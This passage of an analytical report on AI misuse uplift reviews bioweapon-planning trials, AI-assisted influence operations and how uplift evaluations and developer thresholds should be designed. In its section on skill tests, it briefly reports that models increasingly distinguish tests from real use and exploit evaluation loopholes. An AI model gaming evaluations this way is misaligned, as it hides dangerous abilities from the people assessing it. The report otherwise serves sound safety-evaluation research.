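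The reviewers also find weaknesses in the argument. One of them, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (in Eden and colleagues), objects that the book never clearly defines success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that she means a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. South Africa's programme failed by that standard, but Hymans points out that it supplied the assassination weapons its government had asked for. He also notes that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people in other circumstances. The histories are therefore better evidence that military programmes fell short of their goals than that the work was safe or could do little harm.

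Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wonders how the Soviet programme produced anything at all, given how dysfunctional it was. He thinks this makes it a poor test of what genetic engineering could achieve in a better-run programme. The same doubt applies to AI, because a badly run programme might have wasted good advice that a well-run one would have used.

A group that gets some of its expertise from an AI model may need fewer specialists, and so have fewer people to manage and keep quiet. But it would also reveal its work to the company that runs the model, which may be monitoring for this kind of misuse. Nobody has tested whether the benefit of needing fewer people outweighs the added risk of exposure.

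### Two planning exercises

Researchers have tested whether AI improves plans for a biological attack, with conflicting results. RAND ran the first large exercise in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the results, and Walsh (2024) describes the design. RAND recruited 15 teams of three and asked each to plan for one of four harmful outcomes. Every team had internet access. For each outcome, one team also had a chatbot, and another had a different one.

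The plans made with a chatbot were not significantly more or less viable than those made without one. With so few teams for each outcome, one unusually good or bad team could make a large difference. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the method was sensitive to who was on each team, and wanted future tests to include more models and researchers. A small exercise with no significant difference in its results can't establish the much stronger conclusion that Walsh quotes from the time of publication, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor.

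Anthropic got a different result in 2025 with its Claude 4 models. It asked people to spend up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports that the people with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

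Anthropic presents this as an update to the RAND result and points out how much models improved between late 2023 and mid-2025. That improvement probably explains much of the change in results. But the exercises also differed in their tasks, participants and scoring, and Anthropic's groups were small, so the change does not measure how much models improved.

Even a large improvement in a plan may not lead to a completed operation. A grader can check whether a plan describes a step correctly, but not whether the planner could perform it, obtain the materials it requires or avoid arrest. Anthropic says its trial left out practised skill, access to materials and persistence. Participants in the trial worked for two days, whereas Aum kept returning to its biological work over more than three years. Several of Aum's worst problems, such as the panic after the 1990 arrests, would not have shown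 up in a written plan.

The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding, from separate expert testing, that both Claude 4 models made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Newer models probably make fewer such errors.

Some researchers think the remaining barriers are weaker than this suggests. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users through developing such weapons. If they are right, accurate guidance is no longer scarce, but people may still be unable to follow it. The novices in the Active Site trial mostly could not complete their core tasks, though they had older models than are available now.

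### Who receives the help

The planning exercises and laboratory trials mostly tested people working alone or in small teams for a short time. Real actors differ in what they already have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that evaluators should report uplift separately for different types of actor. The histories suggest that each type is usually limited by something different.

| Actor | Usual limit | Likely value of AI help |
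|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Practised skill and access to a laboratory | Better information, with much less help in physical work |
| Organised group | Coordination, secrecy and skill | Potentially more, because members can pool skills and equipment |
| Insider with legitimate access | Intent, and the risk that colleagues will notice | Mostly speed, since the insider already has training and access |
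| State | Management, political priority and intent | A small relative gain that could be large in absolute terms |

An insider may not need a large group. Bleek lists only one other known non-state effort comparable to Aum's, the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent them. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, one trained person with access did what Aum, a wealthy cult, could not, and better information would have helped him little.

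Suppose AI saves each of the 50 scientists in a state programme a tenth of their time. These small savings add up to the work of five extra scientists, which could matter a great deal to a well-run programme. The Soviet programme already had more scientists than it could use effectively, so five more would probably have changed nothing.

Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, argues that terrorists also weigh a biological programme that may never work against conventional attacks that are quick and cheap. AI could change that choice without making anyone more capable, by making a biological attack look easier. Eden and colleagues recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader said his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But Aum's leader, after his own failures, suspected that American warnings were a trick to waste terrorists'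 time.

### Five cases involving working scientists

Evidence of how skilled people use AI comes mainly from the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. The scientists in these cases worked on viruses, venoms and toxins, and some of the research was part of state-supported programmes. In one case, the data suggested that the researcher's group probably had physical access to the viruses it was studying. These scientists had already passed the stages where a novice would be most likely to fail, so testing whether novices can complete laboratory work provides very little information about them.

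Anthropic had designed its earlier safeguards with novices in mind. Its classifiers blocked a funding proposal for research that would have enhanced a virus, but largely did not impede the two projects on venoms and toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifiers are meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons, and these scientists were studying new compounds with possible medical uses. The classifiers also allowed the grant application that Claude drafted in full, because the proposed research focused on weakening a virus.

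How much these scientists gained is unclear. A virologist can write a grant application without AI, so drafting one in an hour with AI is throughput uplift. It speeds up research only if paperwork was holding the research back. As with its cyber cases, Anthropic had no comparison with work done without Claude.

It also could not establish intent. The same experiment can support a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientist doing it may not know which. Anthropic points out that the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The users concealed things, but they were in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so even a scientist with entirely peaceful aims would have had to hide their location. One researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of certain toxins and proteins vague in progress reports, which is harder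 to explain but could still be ordinary official secrecy.

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries to protect people it had not accused of anything, so outsiders can't settle the question or easily check the company's account. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a critic who complained that the company keeps publishing claims nobody can verify.

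The five cases are also atypical. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the five cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can significantly help people who have basic technical training, so its risk assessments now focus more on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to run larger human trials and allow independent assessments by outsiders.

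Anthropic favours checking who users are and where they work before giving them access to its most capable biological models, as well as filtering what they ask. These checks would make access harder for an unknown person with no institution. They would do less to stop a malicious insider, who works at a real laboratory and would probably pass.

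## Influence operations: cheap content and the problem of reach

Influence operations mostly produce text, images and video, which AI can now make very cheaply. They require neither a laboratory nor access to a protected network. If easier preparation leads directly to more harm in any kind of misuse, it should do so in this one. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that language models would make these operations easier to scale, make personalised content cheaper and allow one-to-one persuasion by chatbot.

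Actors have since done all three, but content must pass through several more stages before it does harm. An operation produces content (output), people see it (exposure), some of them change their minds (belief), and some of those act differently as a result (behaviour). Output is fairly easy to count, but the later stages are harder to measure, and most of the evidence does not go beyond exposure.

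### What cheap content saves

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) considers a propagandist who pays people to write short social media posts and could instead pay them to review AI-written drafts. The cost model has five inputs.

| Input | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Worker's wage | $1.41 to $9.53 an hour |
| Posts a worker can write | 5 to 25 an hour |
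| Cost of generating one AI draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| Speed of reviewing compared with writing | Several times faster |
| Share of drafts that are usable | Left open |

The wages and writing speeds come from press reports about Russian operations, and they imply an average cost of $0.44 for a post written by a person. The reviewing speed is less certain because it comes from studies of programmers.

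Ignoring the small cost of running the model, AI saves money when a worker can produce more usable posts per hour by reviewing its drafts than by writing. Suppose a worker can either write 10 posts an hour or review 50 drafts. If a fifth of the drafts are usable, both methods produce 10 posts an hour. If three-quarters are usable, reviewing produces 37 or 38, and each one costs 73% less. The model does not have to be very reliable, because a useless draft wastes only about a minute of the worker's time.

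Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 combinations of estimates. On average, AI started to save money when about 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it cut the cost of content by about two-thirds, or roughly $3 million over ten million posts. Musser estimates from Twitter's public data that operations linked to the governments of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each passed that volume, with at least 15 million tweets by the end of 2021.

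Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. In 2023, Musser expected few operators to work without a reviewer, but some now largely do. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh whose software generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false news stories with little supervision. By Musser's figures, removing the reviewer would cut the cost of a post from 44 cents to at most 2.4 cents.

These savings apply only to making content. The cost model leaves out running fake accounts and finding channels to distribute the posts, and Musser notes that accounts often cost more than content. If content were 30% of an operation's budget, cutting its cost by two-thirds would save only 20% of the total. The operator could spend that money on accounts or advertising, so the savings might still buy some reach.

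Musser also found that AI companies could cancel the savings by monitoring their models and banning propagandists if there were no alternative models. But if a propagandist can switch to an open-source model that performs 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that fits this, a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff that apparently went ahead without ChatGPT after it refused to help. Any one company's model may give a group like that little uplift, even if AI in general helps it a great deal.

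### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a site run by a real Russian influence operation that adopted AI partway through. The site posed as an American news outlet and its journalists were fictional. Until September 2023, the operators copied articles from a few other, mostly partisan sites and changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles published from April to November 2023, ending just before the BBC exposed the site.

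After the change, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The baseline excludes the two months before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. A measure of topic diversity also rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The operators had previously depended on sites that already shared their slant, but they could now translate Russian state media and add that slant to mainstream news.

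Wack and colleagues then ran a survey experiment comparing articles from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were no less persuasive, and readers found the site no less credible. Such evidence about belief is rare in this field, but the researchers recruited the readers, so the experiment did not measure how many people would otherwise have come across the articles.

The study also had no comparison site that continued without AI. The operators changed their sources at the same time, and other things inside the operation may have changed too, so AI may not account for all of the growth. The case doesn't fit the cost model very well either. Copying and pasting already took almost no time, so AI can't have saved much writing time. It gave the operators original wording and control over the slant, and they seem to have used it to choose which stories to run.

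Most of the articles were probably meant as a backdrop rather than to persuade anyone. Wack and colleagues think they made the site look like a working newsroom to readers who arrived at an invented story. The operation spread more than a dozen invented stories through the site. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. So publishing 2.4 times as many background articles would not make 2.4 times as many invented stories succeed.

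AI may have helped the operators more with recovering from exposure. In the months after the BBC's report, several similar sites, made by the same methods, appeared under the names of other American cities. If a site takes little work to replace, exposing it disrupts the operation less.

### How far operations spread

In May 2024, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said that AI did not solve the operators' main problem, which was distribution. As Michigan Public (2024) reported, he thought operators would struggle unless they could put content in front of people in a way that seemed credible. Nimmo had earlier devised the Breakout Scale, the usual measure of how well operations do this. The Brookings Institution published the six-category scale in 2020.

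| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several platforms, or several communities on one platform, but not both |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media |
| Five | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, repeat or respond to it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

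Most known operations score low. None of the five that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), published in November 2025 by the research company Graphika, reviewed seven well-documented campaigns. It found that AI had helped them produce more content faster, but the content was still poor and, judging by engagement, few real people saw it. Researchers had expected AI to produce more sophisticated deception, especially around elections. The finding on quality may already be out of date, but better content would still have to reach an audience.

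OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posted comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to accounts that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI rated the second campaign Category One and found that neither had gained much genuine engagement. The first group's operators seem to have recognised the problem of reach. They used ChatGPT to help write work reports on how to build believable accounts that would last and reach more people, but this evidently did not solve the problem.

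Anthropic rated eight of the influence operations in its September 2026 report.

| Operation | Output | Reach found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | None outside its own network | One |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | Two |
| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of spread to genuine communities | Two |
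| Iranian opposition group in exile | Videos, posts and impersonation of an activist | Its own media outlets and accounts | Two |
| One operator in Bangladesh | 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several platforms, but no evidence of a wider audience | Three |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans and content in six languages | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | Three |
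| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts, reports and testimony | Several platforms, with no confirmed effect on policy | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | National radio, Telegram and local news | Four |

A large output does not guarantee a large audience. A single Claude account supplied the French agency's network with articles in about 20 languages, but they had almost no audience. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election had about 400 staff, who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, and that an estimated 126 million people saw the content on Facebook alone. The French agency produced about as much as that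 campaign did in nine peak weeks. Platforms were much less prepared for such campaigns in 2016, which probably explains more of the difference in reach than the content does.

Early bans may have kept some of these ratings low. Anthropic also has to rely on outside research once an operation's content is public, so it may have missed some of the spread.

The ratings are not entirely consistent either. The Bangladeshi and French operations both appeared on several platforms with no evidence of an audience beyond their own channels, yet one is rated Three and the other Two. The scale also records how an operation spreads rather than how many people it reaches. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation whose YouTube videos collected about 255,000 views but showed no sign of resonating more widely. Some Category Four operations may have had fewer viewers.

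### Borrowing someone else's audience

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did spread. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that wrote about the war between the United States and Iran. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five and the Iranian one Category Four, and that these were the first operations it had considered high-impact.

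The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. They ran a think tank whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that much of the think tank's published work seemed to be original research by those employees. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. AI therefore produced only a minority of the content in OpenAI's highest-rated operation.

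Some of the operators' AI-generated fakes did have consequences. According to Johnson, during protests in Bolivia they released a fake audio clip of a supposed state water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. This one alarming clip, released at a tense moment, had more effect than thousands of ordinary posts usually do.

The Category Five rating comes from a different episode. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. At least one school held such an event. A Peruvian outlet covered it, a Polish one picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring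 professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country. The hoax spread because it drew on an old dispute, and it required hardly any content. The rating depends heavily on one politician's reaction, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

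The Iranian case is a better test of the distribution argument because the same operation tried two channels. It placed almost 100 articles under seven false names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, and it also produced batches of social media comments. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The operators used ChatGPT to help with both, so the difference probably came from the channel and the extra work put into the articles.

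The comparison is partly circular, since an article in an established outlet counts as a breakout however few people read it. Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but this measures its potential audience rather than how many people saw the articles. According to Johnson, the articles often attracted few comments or reactions. OpenAI also found that, across the 30 influence operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This finding has the same circularity wherever it relies on Breakout ratings.

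AI did help the Iranian operators get published. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that ChatGPT made their writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. If so, the difficulty of reaching an audience was partly a writing problem, because fluent articles help persuade the editors who control access to readers. But one of the false authors posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

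An influence operation can look respectable and still reach few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts in Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Cyber Security News reports that the campaign published copied academic articles under false authorship and released an index of countries' sovereignty that praised Russia. The campaign's audience was limited, though its operators had built infrastructure that could grow.

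State media avoid the problem of reach because they already have an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to prepare daily content for a radio station that, according to outside investigators, the Wagner mercenary group had created and funded. In a separate case, people working for Russian state outlets including Sputnik and RT used Claude as a kind of sub-editor, and Anthropic says Claude let one employee produce far more than they could have alone. These organisations resemble the groups with spare live capacity described earlier, since they have airtime to fill and Claude makes it easier to produce content for it.

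More scripts do not bring in more listeners. For an established station, AI may mostly reduce costs or replace staff, with little change in how many people the station reaches. Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to published material, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and copy that went on air, but could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

### Small audiences that matter

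All of this assumes that an operation is meant to reach a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations meant to go viral but fails for those that don't need wide exposure. It proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, how deeply an operation is embedded in a community, and the information contained in AI models.

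The best example is the activist's cloned account mentioned earlier. Members of the Iranian opposition group had an AI agent copy his writing style, and his contacts apparently did not know they were talking to it. The agent sent one invented headline to more than 30 of them. The operators also used tens of thousands of archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The operation is Category Two, like the French agency's unread news sites.

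Thirty people is a tiny audience, but they trusted the activist. Some may have been activists themselves, who could face arrest if the operators led them into a mistake or the files leaked. A view count would not measure harm to them. However, there is no published evidence that any of them changed their minds or did anything as a result.

The campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates aimed at an even more select audience. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent. Anthropic says in its summary of trends that ghost-written testimony was delivered at a live session, but in its account of this case it says it could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. If diplomats heard it, a speech to a few hundred people could matter more than a month of posts from 300 fake influencers.

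Investigators often cannot see an influence operation's covert work at all. In a case it called "Vague Focus", OpenAI rated the public side of an operation at the low end of Category Two but said there was not enough evidence to assess its social engineering and other covert work. If the covert work was the main purpose, the low rating covers only the least important part of the operation.

The new framework will face the same shortage of evidence. Measuring trust within a private group requires access to that group, and an AI company usually sees only one side of the relationship. The paper's criticism of the Breakout Scale is right even if the replacement it proposes turns out to be hard to use.

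### When chatbots repeat the story

AI can also distribute content that others have planted. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

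The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several chatbots about the accusation. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. They had little reliable reporting to draw on at that point. Search engines have had the same weakness for years, but a chatbot gives an answer instead of a list of links, which may make the claim more believable.

This is an exception to the idea that operators have to build or borrow an audience. The chatbots already had users, and the Russian group needed nothing extra to reach them. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the group may have benefited by accident.

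We do not know how much the chatbots added to the video's reach. NewsGuard tested what they would tell someone who asked but did not measure how many voters asked, and many of those who did may have already seen the video. The article's suggestion that chatbots reach a much broader audience than any social media post is therefore a guess. Unlike most distribution channels, chatbots are largely controlled by a few companies, which could make them warn users when there is little information about a new claim.

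### From exposure to belief and behaviour

How much an influence operation gains from extra content depends on whether that content reaches new people. Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts, each seen by a different 50 people. One viewer in 1,000 changes their mind, and one in ten of those acts on it. The operation reaches 50,000 people, changes 50 minds and prompts five actions. If AI increases output tenfold and the new posts reach new people at the same rate, there will be 50 actions. If the same 50,000 people see all the new posts, the number may hardly rise.

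The French and Chinese cases look more like the second result, or worse, because their posts reached almost no one. Distribution seems to be the bottleneck for such operations. The Iranian articles show that better writing can ease it somewhat, and the case of the impersonated activist shows that some operations don't need wide distribution.

Exposure figures can also be unreliable, because an influence operation may fake its own view counts. The company targeting Malaysia kept a dashboard with view counts in the millions for one official's account, but its own software supplied the figures, and the system let users order artificial views. Anthropic could not verify any of the figures.

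The DC Weekly survey is the most direct evidence here about effects on belief, and it shows only that AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the ones the site had previously copied. Researchers still disagree about whether even Russia's 2016 campaign had much effect, despite its enormous estimated audience. People who saw the posts may already have agreed with them, and there is no record of what they would have thought without seeing them.

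In a few cases, a deception led particular people to take specific actions. Editors published work by false authors, a Peruvian school held an event, and the Bolivian government issued a denial. These deceptions did not necessarily change what the public believed. None of the evidence shows that AI-generated content changed how people voted, though such an effect could be too small or too scattered to detect.

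Operators may not need to change anyone's mind to stay in business. The French agency and the Turkish company sold influence as a service, and the operators of the Iranian articles and the data-centre posts also seem to have been contractors. A client who pays for posts and view counts may keep paying without learning whether the posts influenced anyone. Cheaper content makes that business more profitable, so the number of operations could grow even if most still reach almost nobody.

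## What uplift evaluations should measure

For cyberattacks, biology and influence operations, the easiest results to get are mostly about preparation. The results closest to harm are slow, expensive or unethical to produce.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Stages it covers | What it misses | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill tests of a model alone | Usually one task, most often in preparation | Whether a person could use the help, and whether the task was a bottleneck | Models outgrow a test within months, but evaluators can rerun it on each new model |
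| Human uplift studies | The tasks that participants attempt, on paper or in practice | Secrecy, access, intent and actors nobody can recruit | Often before publication |
| End-to-end tests | A whole chain in a simulated setting | Defenders who respond, and an attacker's reasons for giving up | Within months |
| Records of misuse | Whatever a company or investigator can see | Undetected users, and what the same people would have done without AI | Published cases mostly involve older models |
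| Measured harm | The complete chain, including the payoff | How much AI contributed, and harm that has not happened yet | It stays true as history but is a poor guide to new models |

Skill tests are cheap enough to run on every new model. But a high score can mean that the answers were in the training data, and a test becomes useless once models get nearly everything right. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Low scores have also become less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before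 release.

End-to-end tests can go out of date almost as fast. AISI's *Zero Energy* range was too hard for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and too easy for GPT-6 Astra about two months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives Astra's release date as 3 September.

Records of misuse show what real attackers did, but mostly with older, weaker models. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reports that only one case in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) involved the company's newer and more powerful Fable or Mythos models, and that case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities.

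Measuring actual harm covers the stages that nobody can imitate in a test, but it requires many events. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of past plots by non-state actors. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to the use of an agent and none caused 100 or more casualties. Suppose the true chance of that many casualties is 1% per plot and AI doubles it to 2%. Another 89 plots would then produce an average of 1.8 such events instead of 0.9, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Waiting for enough events to measure the change would defeat the purpose of the evaluation.

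Ordinary cybercrime provides plenty of incidents to study, but it is hard to tell which of them AI caused. Aguirre and colleagues at RAND recommend a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. That would help, but the attackers who adopt AI first may already have been the most active.

### Measuring stages and users separately

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. The review proposes that evaluators separately measure information acquisition, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

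Uplift evaluations should measure troubleshooting and recovery separately, because a person can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a model may correctly tell someone why an experiment failed when they have no materials left for another attempt. Separate measures would also have made it easier to tell why participants in the Active Site trial failed.

The review also recommends separate results for lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states, which gives 20 combinations across the five measures. Published trials have mostly covered individual novices. Many of the other combinations will remain without results, because researchers cannot randomly assign AI access to weapons programmes. It is better to report those gaps than to apply the results for novices to everyone.

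Evaluators also need to specify what equipment people can use. The review describes a robotic system that did routine cell culture about as well as people do by hand. Someone with access to such a machine needs less manual skill, so a trial in which everyone works by hand would not measure how much AI helps that person.

Aguirre and colleagues call for standard benchmarks for cyberattack uplift and tools for collecting and analysing the data. They want researchers to focus on bottleneck tasks where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks, and regulators to require AI developers to report potential uplift. A useful standard would have to specify the tasks, the comparison group and the participants' skill. The "onboarding" uplift that RAND found is a reason to count how many people start a task and keep going, as well as how many finish.

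The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, suggests some bottleneck tasks for cyberattacks. Its members would check whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five things:

- planning an attack
- discovering a zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining further access inside a system
- attacking a hardened target without human help

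The first three items on the list are preparation. None of the five covers laundering money or finding buyers for stolen data, which may be what limits criminals who can already break in. A model could improve at all five without removing that limit. The forum also leaves open how to weigh a small benefit to thousands of novices against a large benefit to one group.

### A formula for material uplift

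Most developers say they will act on "significant" or "meaningful" uplift without defining either word. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, propose a definition. People with some relevant education but no completed degree in the field write plans for an attack, and experts score each stage without knowing who had AI. The experts also estimate the chance that the whole plan would succeed. A model provides "material uplift" if at least one score meets both of these conditions:

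Average score with AI − average score without AI ≥ 10% of the scale

p < 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons

The criteria must be met both when people use AI to write a plan from scratch ("generative" uplift) and when they use it to improve an existing plan ("revisionist" uplift). The required increase is 10 points on a percentage scale. The correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, so a study with 40 comparisons needs a p value below 0.00125. This prevents one chance result among many from triggering an alarm, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss.

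The study had three groups in each field. One planned with only the internet, one planned with AI, and one planned with the internet on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. In all, 527 participants produced plans, and 67 experts assessed them. The model was a version not yet released.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the model's instruction reached expert level in at least 10% of sampled conversations, and whether the plans were likely enough to work. For the second check, they compared the experts' estimates with how often past plots had got that far.

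| Field | Material uplift | Conversations rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery with AI | Threshold from past plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (acquiring and smuggling material) | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields but provided material uplift in only one. A developer that tested only the quality of instruction would have raised an alarm in all four. In response to the result, the developers added safeguards for the radiological field and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

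The formula's 10-point rule is hard to meet for unlikely events. Technical experts put the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans written with AI at about 2.6%, which could not have counted as material uplift even if the plans written without AI had no chance at all. A ninefold rise from 1% to 9% would also fail, while a rise from 50% to 60% would pass. For rare and severe outcomes, evaluators should also set a threshold for the ratio of the two probabilities.

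Requiring both generative and revisionist uplift can hide a real danger, because an attacker needs only one. Gupta and colleagues found that the two effects went in opposite directions in at least one field. Under this requirement, a model that greatly helps people start from nothing would pass if it also made existing plans slightly worse.

The revisionist comparison also lacks a control group, because nobody revised a plan without AI. Participants had six hours on the first day and another four on the second, so any improvement could come partly from the extra time. A fourth group that revised its plans with only the internet would fix this.

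The thresholds from past plots make comparisons between fields misleading. Few radiological plots got as far as using an agent, so the threshold for that field is only 7%, compared with 55% for the chemical field. This check does not measure uplift either, because it covers only plans made with AI.

Finally, the study leaves out people with more training. Gupta and colleagues argue that including them would confuse existing expertise with help from AI and inflate the result. But random assignment would put similar expertise in both groups, so that expertise would not inflate the difference between them. A better reason to exclude trained people is that most safety policies focus on novices. However, the study then misses people in the middle of the S-shaped curve, who may gain the most.

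### Lessons from running a trial

Nobody carried out the plans in that study, and its developers rightly say that nobody should. Laboratory trials with harmless materials come closer to the physical work, but they take much longer. In an article that METR published, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial describes the practical difficulties.

Timing was the main problem. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The article proposes running large trials on a separate schedule, about every six months, to check whether the quick tests are reliable. Several models could share one trial. This schedule works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once anyone can download the model.

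The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is comparable to the cost of creating a good biology benchmark, and most of it was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and according to the article, the main shortage was skilled operations staff.

Trials of expert teams will be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. According to the article, trials may also understate how much AI would help a determined attacker if participants haven't learned to use it well.

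What researchers measure strongly affects how many people a trial needs. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the success rate. If 5% of people complete the whole chain without AI, the trial needs about 430 people in each group. If researchers instead measure a stage that 20% of people pass without AI, about 80 in each group are enough. They still need some people to attempt the whole chain, though, to learn whether help at one stage carries over to the next.

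The article recommends recording predictions before a trial starts. Otherwise, people can easily decide afterwards that everyone expected the result, whatever it was. It would be better still to agree beforehand on what a company would do in response to each possible result.

### What the companies' thresholds require

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. The last column below is an inference from their wording.

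| Threshold | Main wording | Actor | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber Tier 2 | Removing bottlenecks, including by end-to-end automation | Small organisations | Complete attacks on reasonably protected test networks, or automated discovery and use of valuable flaws |
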